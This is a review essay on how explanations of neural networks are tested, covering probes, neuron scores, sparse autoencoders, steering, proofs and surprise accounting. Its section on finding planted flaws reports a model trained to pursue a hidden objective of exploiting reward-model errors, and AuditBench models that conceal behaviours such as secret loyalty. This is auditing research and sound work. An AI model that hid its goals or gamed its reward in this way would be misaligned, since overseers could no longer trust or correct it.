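The 1 counts the trained network itself, which would be just one more draw from the same pool as the random networks if training made no difference. With 20 random networks, the trained one would then score highest by chance 1 time in 21. So even if it beats all 20, the p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. If one random network scores at least as high, the p-value is 2/21, or about 0.095. With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101.

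Twenty networks are enough for one result but not for a search through many. Suppose a researcher tests 12 layers and calls a layer significant if it beats all 20 random networks. If the layers were independent and training had made no difference to any of them, the chance of at least one false alarm would be

1 − (20/21)¹² ≈ 0.44

To keep the overall risk at 5% with the simplest correction, the researcher would need a p-value of at most 0.05/12 for each layer, which requires at least 239 random networks.

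The paper tries the test on probes, with 100 random networks each time. Probes could separate positive from negative film reviews well above chance at every layer of the language model BERT, but the test could not distinguish BERT from its random versions at any layer. Probes for parts of speech beat the random networks only in the middle layers. In the second-smallest Pythia model, a probe could partly predict a place's location from the embedding of its name, before any layer had processed it. The trained layers kept this information better than random layers did, and the difference was clear by the last layer.

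BERT's other layers may still contain information about parts of speech despite these results. Much of that information is already in the words and survives a pass through random layers. Comparing BERT with random networks therefore measures only what training added, whereas comparing it with guessing also counts the information that was already there.

Researchers can choose other kinds of random network for other questions. If they keep the embeddings and scramble everything else, they test what the layers add to the embeddings. If they rotate a representation, as Bau and colleagues did, they test whether single units matter more than mixtures of units. Several of these controls need no retraining, so they are practical even for large models. But the paper calls the test a low bar, because a network's score can easily beat chance even when several incompatible explanations fit the network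 equally well.

### Scores that miss wrong labels

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* checks whether scores fall when explanations get worse. It covers how 19 studies graded descriptions of units, from surveys of volunteers to predictions by language models. Nearly all of them compare a list of the unit's activity on each input with a list of whether the described concept is present in each input. The paper compares 18 ways of turning the two lists into a score.

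It then alters the second list in two tests. The missing-labels test deletes half of the concept's labels at random, as if the description were too narrow. The extra-labels test adds false labels, as if the description were too broad. A valid score should fall in both tests.

Suppose a unit has the value 1 on ten pictures of dogs and 0 on 990 other pictures, so that "dog" is a perfect description. Four scores respond to the damage like this:

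| Labels | Recall | AUC | Difference in average activity | Intersection over union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Five dog labels missing | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.995 | 0.5 |
| Ten false dog labels added | 1 | 0.995 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Recall is the share of the unit's active pictures that have the label. AUC is the chance that the label ranks an active picture above an inactive one, with ties counting as half. The third score is the unit's average value on labelled pictures minus its average on unlabelled ones. Each of these three scores barely changes under one kind of damage, either because it ignores the inactive pictures or because there are so many of them that ten mistakes have little effect on the average. Intersection over union, which Bau and colleagues used to label units, falls by half under both kinds of damage.

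Only five of the 18 scores passed the paper's tests: intersection over union, the F1-score, Pearson correlation, cosine similarity and AUPRC, which is similar to AUC but works better for rare concepts. Recall, AUC and the difference in averages were among those that failed.

The failure of recall matters most because people use recall whenever they check whether a description fits the inputs that most activate a unit. This is perhaps the most common way to check a description. Raters would accept "animal" for the dog unit, since every dog is an animal. Bau and colleagues had raters check their labels this way, so some of the accepted labels may have been too broad.

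Correlation also failed when researchers computed it only on the inputs that caused the strongest activation and a few random ones, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done to save money. In the example, a random sample of ten pictures would contain none of the ten false labels about 90% of the time, and the description would then get a perfect score.

Passing both tests is a minimum requirement, as the paper says. The scores also concern only which inputs activate a unit, not what the unit does to the output, so Chanin could shuffle an SAE's decoder without changing several of its benchmark scores.

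### Networks with a known answer

The tests so far compare an explanation with something worse. If researchers know the correct explanation, they can also check whether it gets the highest score. Suppose a network's true circuit has six connections, and a search proposes eight, of which five are right. If the proposal gets as high a faithfulness score as the true circuit, the score doesn't reflect the three extra connections or the missing one.

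Tracr, a compiler that researchers at DeepMind released in 2023, converts a short program into the weights of a transformer. The program might, for example, count how often each letter appears in a word. Each variable in the program has its own place in the network, so the correct circuit is known exactly. The main objection to Tracr is that its networks are tidier than networks that learn from data, which rarely give each variable a separate place. Most of a compiled network's weights are also zero.

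InterpBench, a 2024 collection of small transformers, has known circuits and weights that look more like those of ordinary networks. Its networks learn by gradient descent, but the training also swaps values between inputs and penalises the network if the output doesn't match that of a chosen program. A swap inside the intended circuit must change the output as it would in the program, and a swap outside it must change nothing. Because this training keeps the rest of the network from affecting the output, there are no backup pathways like circuit B, which are among the hardest things for circuit searches to handle.

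The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (2025) tests methods on four tasks and five models, one of them from InterpBench. The first part compares methods for finding circuits. The best ones estimated each connection's effect from gradients or learned which connections to keep. The second part compares methods for finding where a model stores a given variable, such as the digit to carry in a sum. A method that learned the right direction from labelled examples did best, and SAE features did no better than the model's ordinary units. Most of the models learned their tasks in the usual way, so nobody knows their true circuits. For these models, the benchmark has to score circuits by faithfulness, whose own validity is in question.

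Researchers can test SAEs on artificial representations built from features they have chosen. Korznikov and colleagues made 3,200 features as random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and trained four SAE designs to find them. Some features were common and others very rare, as in real models. All four designs rebuilt about 71% of the variation in the representations. Three recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all of them common ones, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. When all the features were equally common, TopK found 99.9% of them, while another design found only three of the 3,200 and still rebuilt about 67% of the variation. Rebuilding a representation well is therefore very weak evidence of finding the features behind it.

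TopK's success did not carry over to a real language model, where its handicapped versions came about as close to its fully trained version as the other designs' handicapped versions did to theirs. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that TopK's advantage was an artefact of the artificial data. They think more realistic data would make the task harder, since the features in their artificial data were independent of one another, unlike real ones. If so, failure on easy artificial data is a reason to doubt a method, but success there is not enough to show that it will work on a trained network.

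### Claims that could turn out wrong

All these checks require a claim specific enough to be proven wrong. Leavitt and Morcos argue that interpretability researchers too often start with a picture that gives a strong feeling of understanding, and never say what result would show that the feeling was mistaken.

One of their examples, which they credit to Huszár, is a unit that responds to white noise, the static on an untuned television. To see what the unit detects, a researcher might have a program generate the image that activates it most. The program may produce a plain grey square. Grey is the average of all such static, and in that sense the most typical image, but no actual static looks like it. Someone who saw only the grey square would conclude that the unit detects grey squares. Showing the unit both grey squares and static would quickly test that conclusion.

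Leavitt and Morcos want researchers to keep using intuition, but to turn it into hypotheses with a stated alternative. The claim "this unit detects dogs" is hard to refute, because its defender can always dismiss exceptions as noise. It becomes much easier to refute if the defender predicts that the unit will be active on drawings of dogs but not on photographs of wolves, and that removing it will hurt dog recognition more than removing a random unit would.

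*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the right test is not obvious from the data at hand. A model translates English into Spanish, where "doctor" must be masculine or feminine. In its training data, every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. A unit that is active whenever the model picks the masculine form might represent "doctor", which would be a bias, or "man", which would not. Telling the two apart requires a sentence unlike those in the training data, such as one about a male teacher.

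Lee and colleagues ask that claims about networks be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, where a predictive claim says what will happen in conditions nobody has tried yet. They rate four families of methods, and none meets all three standards:

| Family | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
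| Attention weights | No | No | No |
| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

A concept bottleneck model first predicts concepts that experts have named, such as signs of arthritis in a knee X-ray, and then bases its answer on those concepts. A doctor can correct a concept and see whether the answer changes, which makes claims about the model easy to test.

The ratings are judgements, and five of the twelve are "maybe". They apply to families of explanations, and a single claim can deserve a higher rating than its family. For example, Gao and colleagues' account of how a sparse transformer counts brackets predicted a mistake that the full model then made. Reproducibility is the only standard that probes clearly meet, and it is not enough by itself, because a probe can also find sentiment repeatedly in random copies of BERT.

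## Usefulness of explanations for predicting, repairing and proving

Even a probe that works on random copies of BERT could be useful to someone who only wants to sort film reviews, and some researchers think such uses are the right test of an explanation. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2018) argue that interpretability should be judged by how a model's users behave, not by its builder's intuition. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) apply a similar standard to researchers' own tools in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* They argue that if sparse autoencoders help people understand networks, they should improve results on a real task that is hard to fake.

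### Guessing the price of an apartment

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices in New York. Most had help from a linear model, presented in one of four forms. It used either two facts about the apartment or eight, and it showed either its weights or only its prediction. The two-fact model added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, plus a constant. On nearly all the apartments, the rounded predictions were the same in all four forms, so any difference in participants' behaviour had to come from how the model was presented.

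In the first experiment, people looked at 12 apartments. For each one, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. This gives two measures:

simulation error = |model's prediction − person's guess of that prediction|

deviation = |model's prediction − person's own estimate of the price|

People who saw the weights of the two-fact model predicted its output with clearly less error than the other groups did for their models. This made it the most interpretable version by forward simulation, a common human-grounded test. But on ordinary apartments, they followed the model's predictions no more closely than people who saw only the predictions of the eight-fact model. Following them more closely would have helped, because the model was more accurate than the people using it.

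The last apartment tested whether people would notice a bad prediction. It had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms, which few buyers would pay, so a good user should have deviated a lot from the prediction. People who could see the weights deviated less than people who could not, so their estimates were worse.

| Experiment | People | What was different | Were people who saw the weights worse at correcting the model? |
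|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Yes |
| 2 | 750 | Prices divided by ten, to match the rest of the United States | Yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated every price before they saw the model | No clear difference |
| 4 | 800 | Some people saw a warning that the apartment was unusual | Yes without the warning, no clear difference with it |

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the weights gave people so much to look at that they overlooked the unusual number of bathrooms. The fourth experiment supports this, since a warning about the bathrooms removed the disadvantage. Another possible cause in the first two experiments is that people who could simulate the model well had just written down its inflated price, and then kept their own estimates close to it.

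The participants were lay people judging one kind of model in one kind of task, and a doctor reading a model over several weeks might do better. Seeing the weights made participants worse at pricing apartments, but it helped the researchers find faults in the model. They designed the trap by noticing how much a bathroom added to the model's predicted price, and they say this would have been harder with a black box.

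### Guessing a language model's next answer

Researchers often use counterfactual simulation to test language models' verbal explanations of their own behavior. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) defines this as a test in which a person sees an input, the model's output and an explanation, then predicts what the model will do when the input changes.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested whether GPT-4's explanations helped 28 volunteers predict its answers. The volunteers saw a yes-or-no question and GPT-4's answer, then predicted how GPT-4 would answer a related question. For example, the first question might be about a car and the second about a sports car. The volunteers made their predictions first without GPT-4's explanation and then with it.

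With the explanations, accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4% and average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Each condition had 700 predictions, so the gain in accuracy amounts to 14 more correct predictions. Two independent sets of 700 would typically differ by about 2.6 percentage points by chance. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that the explanations improved accuracy, though it is much better evidence that they made people more confident.

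The volunteers' comments suggest why the gain was small. An explanation helped them when it contained a rule that GPT-4 would also apply to the second question, but misled them when it contained a persuasive detail irrelevant to the second answer. One volunteer read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs and concluded that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous.

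Using language models as the predictors would be cheaper than using people, but they may be poor substitutes. In the same study, explanations improved a weaker model's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and a stronger model's by about 15. On the questions that people also answered, the model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) also uses models as predictors, five of them, ranging from the small Gemma-3-12B to Claude Opus 4.8. Explanations from ordinary models helped none of them. Explanations from models trained to explain themselves helped the weak predictors but misled the strong ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong. The training would have looked successful if only weak predictors had been tested.

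### How often researchers test explanations on people

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a large database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 had terms such as "user interview" or "human evaluation" in the title or abstract. Suh and colleagues read these and found that 128 had tested a method on people, which is 0.7% of the 18,254 papers.

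The true share is probably higher. The search would have missed a paper that described its user study in other terms or mentioned it only in the main text. The count of about 300 papers that Rawal and colleagues cite gave a much higher share, one in seven, which Suh and colleagues report as one in five. Suh and colleagues point out that even if their search missed nine out of ten studies, the share would be only 7%.

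Many of the reviewed tests were weak. Thirteen papers did not report how many people took part, and some had only two or three experts. Many tests only asked people whether they found the method explainable, or had them compare it with an obviously bad explanation. Asking people's opinion is not enough. In the first apartment experiment, people reported more confidence in the two-fact model with visible weights than in the eight-fact black box, but they did not use it any better.

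### Sparse autoencoders as detectors

A natural use of an SAE is to build detectors. If a few of its features indicate that a text is about basketball, a classifier that uses only those features might learn to detect the topic from very few examples. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 classification tasks, using representations from Google's Gemma 2 9B. They compared classifiers built on 16 or 128 SAE features with standard methods, such as logistic regression, applied directly to the representations.

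With enough methods and tasks, an SAE classifier is bound to score best sometimes by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore imagined an engineer who picks the method that does best on validation data and is then judged on separate test data. They asked whether the engineer's results improve when SAE classifiers are added to the available methods. If an SAE classifier scored 0.92 on validation data and 0.88 on test data, while logistic regression scored 0.91 and 0.90, the engineer would choose the SAE classifier and score 0.02 lower on the test data than with logistic regression.

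With plenty of data, the engineer chose an SAE for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. SAEs also brought no overall gain when training examples were scarce or one class was rare. In direct comparisons with logistic regression, they did no better when some labels were wrong, and they often did worse when the test texts differed from the training texts. One feature, described as "mentions of living rooms", detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English (AUC 0.99) but much less reliably after the texts were translated into French (AUC 0.64). The description gave no indication that the feature would do worse in French.

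An earlier report from Anthropic had found a small advantage for SAEs when a classifier could use every word of a text and not just the last one. Kantamneni and colleagues reproduced a similar result. SAEs beat the standard methods on 2.2% of tasks when both used only the last word, and on 19.6% when only the SAEs could use all the words. The figure fell to 8.7% when the standard methods also had a good way of combining words, so most of the apparent advantage came from comparing SAEs with a weak baseline.

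SAEs also seemed good at finding faults in data, but logistic regression revealed the same faults once the researchers looked at the examples to which it responded most strongly. One SAE feature responded to ungrammatical sentences, and many of the sentences on which it disagreed with the official labels really were ungrammatical. Another showed that, in a collection of human and AI-written texts, the AI texts more often ended with a full stop, which made them easier to identify. SAEs still have a practical advantage because websites already offer descriptions of their features, and one SAE can point to several separate patterns that a single classifier would blend together.

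### Changing what a model does

An explanation might also help people repair or control a model. In an example from Lee and colleagues, concept bottleneck models that read knee X-rays made significantly better predictions when experts corrected the concepts the models had detected. But experts have to choose and label the concepts first, and their choices don't transfer easily to another task.

SAEs promise to do without such labels. To steer a language model, researchers fix one feature at a high value while the model writes. If the feature stands for baseball, the text should turn to baseball. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared this with other ways of getting the same result, using 500 concepts for each of four layers in two Gemma models. Another language model gave each text a score of 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, for following the user's instruction and for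 fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

A text with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 3/(0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5. If any score is zero, the overall score is zero, so a method can't score well by repeating "baseball" until the text makes no sense.

Asking the model to include the concept worked best, and further training came second. SAEs were not competitive. They also did poorly at detecting concepts. One of the best detection methods simply subtracts the average representation of texts without the concept from the average representation of texts with it.

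Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, think this result underrates SAEs because it relied on feature descriptions written by language models. They instead matched features to topics using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites whose users tag each post. They also kept only features that seemed likely to affect the model's output, and tuned each one's strength separately. SAEs then performed almost as well as a standard method of further training, but still did not fully match prompting.

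So part of the problem was that people had the wrong descriptions of the features. For example, Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that picked out Italian places with an AUC of 0.989, although its description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Researchers can use labelled data to find the right feature, but SAEs then lose much of their advantage over methods that learn a direction from labelled data.

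Jørgensen and Hansen add that the comparison with prompting may be unfair, since developers train these models to follow instructions. This unfairness matters little to someone who just wants text about baseball, but more to someone who wants to know whether a feature has the role its label suggests, because prompting can't answer that question.

SAEs did help on a few tasks. Kantamneni and colleagues cite one study in which SAEs were better than other methods at stopping a model from writing regular expressions, which are code for matching text, when labelled examples were scarce. Lee and colleagues warn that such repairs may not hold elsewhere. In one case, a feature for refusing requests that researchers had found in chat data did not carry over to ordinary web text.

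### Finding a planted flaw

Prompting is a strong alternative to interpretability when people know what they want the model to do. An auditor who suspects a flaw but doesn't know what it is might have more need to examine the model's internals. Researchers check this with a kind of known-answer test, in which they plant flaws for others to find.

In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective. Developers often train a language model using a reward model, a second model that scores its answers. Marks and colleagues taught their language model about supposed errors in reward models, such as giving recipes higher scores when they include chocolate, and trained it to exploit some of them. It also exploited errors that it had been taught about but not trained to exploit, so it seemed to have learned a general aim of getting high scores from the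 reward model.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing any of this. Three had access to its weights and training data, and all three discovered the objective, using SAEs, searches of the training data and conversations with the model. The fourth team could only talk to the model and did not discover the objective.

This result is encouraging, but it does not show how much the internals contributed. The successful teams had the training data as well as the weights, and the data included documents that described the errors. A team with the data but no weights might have succeeded too. Only one team lacked this access, and it may have been unlucky or less skilled.

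AuditBench, a 2026 benchmark, compares how much different sets of tools help an AI agent find hidden behaviours in language models. It contains 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country, which the model does not disclose when asked. Tools that read the model's internals helped in some cases, but the agent succeeded most often with tools that only prompt the model, especially those that use another model to write varied prompts. Some tools produced good evidence when tested alone but did not make the agent more successful, presumably because it could not interpret the evidence.

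On present evidence, examining a model's internals can help an auditor, but behavioural methods are at least as good for finding most planted flaws. Planted flaws may be easier to bring out in conversation than flaws that arise on their own, or flaws in a model that can recognise a test.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

In 2024, Gross and colleagues proposed a use for explanations that does not depend on the skill of whoever receives them. They turned explanations of small transformers into proofs that the transformers reach at least a certain accuracy. The transformers' task was to output the largest number in a short list.

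If the list has four numbers, each from 0 to 63, there are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible lists. Running the network on all of them would prove exactly how accurate it is without requiring any understanding of how it works.

Suppose someone explains that the network's attention layer gives most weight to the largest number and then copies it to the output. This suggests a shorter proof, which checks for each possible largest number, each smaller number and each wrong output whether the smaller number could draw enough attention to make the network give the wrong output. That takes at most 64 × 64 × 64 = 262,144 checks. Each check covers a huge number of lists because it uses the worst case for the other numbers.

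Suppose the checks succeed whenever the smaller number is at least two below the largest, but fail when it is only one below. The proof then covers every list that does not contain the number just below its largest. There are 63⁴ + 1 = 15,752,962 of these, so the network's accuracy is at least

15,752,962 / 16,777,216 ≈ 93.9%

The proof is about 64 times shorter than trying every list, but it gives a looser bound on the network's accuracy, which may actually be 99.9%.

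The length of the proof and the tightness of the bound together give a score for the explanation. A vague explanation doesn't rule out enough cases to shorten the proof, and a false one makes the checks fail. If the network gave most attention to the smallest number, a proof based on the explanation above would guarantee almost nothing, but anything it did guarantee would still be true, because each check uses the network's real weights.

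Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies and applied them to 151 networks trained from different random seeds. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the network, and more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds. This is unusually good evidence that a score for explanations measures what it should.

The method has not scaled far. The networks had one attention layer and none of the ordinary units that make up much of a language model. The main obstacle is noise. A simple description of a network's weights always leaves small remainders, and a proof has to assume that they all push in the worst direction. If 100 remainders are each 0.1 in size, they could add up to 10. If their signs are random, their total will typically be only about 1:

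0.1 × √100 = 1

A proof must allow for 10, and these allowances grow from layer to layer until the bound is worthless.

### Counting what remains surprising

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to avoid this by giving up certainty. Its explanations may assume that remainders behave like random numbers unless someone points out a reason why they don't. Such an explanation can't guarantee anything, so one needs another way to tell whether it is good. In 2024, ARC proposed surprise accounting:

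total surprise = surprise in the explanation + surprise left in the behaviour

An event with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits, so guessing one coin toss correctly has a surprise of one bit, and guessing ten in a row has a surprise of ten bits.

Take a logic circuit with ten binary inputs. It picks one input, picks again from the same ten, reverses each pick or leaves it alone, and outputs 1 if at least one of the two results is 1. The choices of inputs and reversals look random, yet the output is 1 for all 1,024 possible inputs. Here are three accounts of this:

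| Account | Surprise in the explanation | Surprise left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, so each output is like a coin toss | 0 | 1,024 bits | 1,024 bits |
| An "or" of two unrelated values is 1 three-quarters of the time | 0 | 1,024 × log₂(4/3) ≈ 425 bits | 425 bits |
| Both picks are the same input, and only one is reversed | log₂ 20 ≈ 4.3 bits | 0 | 4.3 bits |

The third account relies on a coincidence. The second pick matches the first with a probability of 1 in 10, and exactly one of the two is reversed with a probability of 1 in 2, so the combined probability is 1 in 20, or 4.3 bits. The output is then unsurprising, because either an input or its reverse must be 1.

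The total penalises two kinds of bad explanation. An explanation with too little detail leaves the behaviour surprising, while a list of all 1,024 outputs leaves no surprise but adds 1,024 bits of its own. The total also depends on what one treats as random at the start. If the circuit's designer always picked the same input twice, that choice would add nothing to the total. For a trained network, it is harder to say what should count as a coincidence, and the worked examples so far are very small.

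### Estimating an average without running the network

ARC's more recent goal is to learn more from a network's structure than one could learn by sampling, which makes sampling a practical baseline for explanations. Sampling can estimate a network's average output by running it on random inputs and averaging the results. An explanation should allow a better estimate for the same amount of computation.

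Suppose a unit computes 3x + 4y and replaces negative totals with zero, where x and y are independent and follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The total 3x + 4y is also normal, with standard deviation √(3² + 4²) = 5. The average of a normal variable after its negative values have become zero is its standard deviation divided by √(2π), so the unit's average is

5 / √(2π) ≈ 1.99

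This takes a few operations. The unit's value has a standard deviation of about 2.9, so an estimate from n random inputs has a typical error of 2.9/√n. Reducing the error to 0.01 would take about 85,000 inputs.

Deeper layers are harder because their inputs are no longer normal or independent. ARC carries an approximate description of the values from one layer to the next, with correction terms for departures from normality and independence. For sufficiently wide networks with random weights, ARC reports that this method reaches a given accuracy with less computation than sampling. The method is particularly promising for rare events. If a network does something harmful once in a billion inputs, a million samples will almost certainly miss it, but a calculation based on the network's structure might detect it.

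But a network with random weights has learned nothing. Training creates the kinds of coincidence that the simple calculation leaves out, such as two units that cancel each other out, and someone has to find them before the estimate can be right. Nobody has yet shown that this is possible for a language model.

### Useful but false, true but useless

The main objection to all of this is that an explanation can be useful or true without being both. A sailor can navigate by assuming that the stars move around the Earth. Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary highlights are useful and false in the same way. Conversely, the weights of the apartment model were a completely accurate account of it, but they made people's estimates worse.

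The objection also applies to the SAE comparisons. When logistic regression beats an SAE at detecting a topic, the SAE's features may still be real but not needed for the task. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that even a list of the model's true features might give a classifier only a slight advantage.

A pragmatist can reply that we should judge an explanation by more than one use. The sailor's theory works for steering a ship but would fail for sending a probe to Mars. The imaginary highlights would fail to predict what happens when a highlighted word is deleted. Each new task is another chance to expose a false explanation, and Lee and colleagues want explanations tested on different kinds of task, including fixing known faults, detecting hidden ones and predicting unseen ones. The pragmatist can also ask why researchers should spend years looking for explanations that are true but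 useless.

I find the reply convincing about false explanations, as long as the tasks are varied and at least some involve changing the network or giving it unfamiliar inputs. In practice, most explanations are tested on one task or none. The reply is weaker about true explanations that have no use yet. For example, researchers worked out how small networks do modular addition, a task nobody needs a neural network for, and only later could others use the result to test their methods. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists pragmatic interpretability, which aims at specific safety tasks, and ambitious interpretability, which aims at a complete account of the mechanism, as separate research programmes. Someone doing ambitious interpretability can fairly keep working on an explanation that loses to logistic regression today, but has reason not to present it as a better detector.
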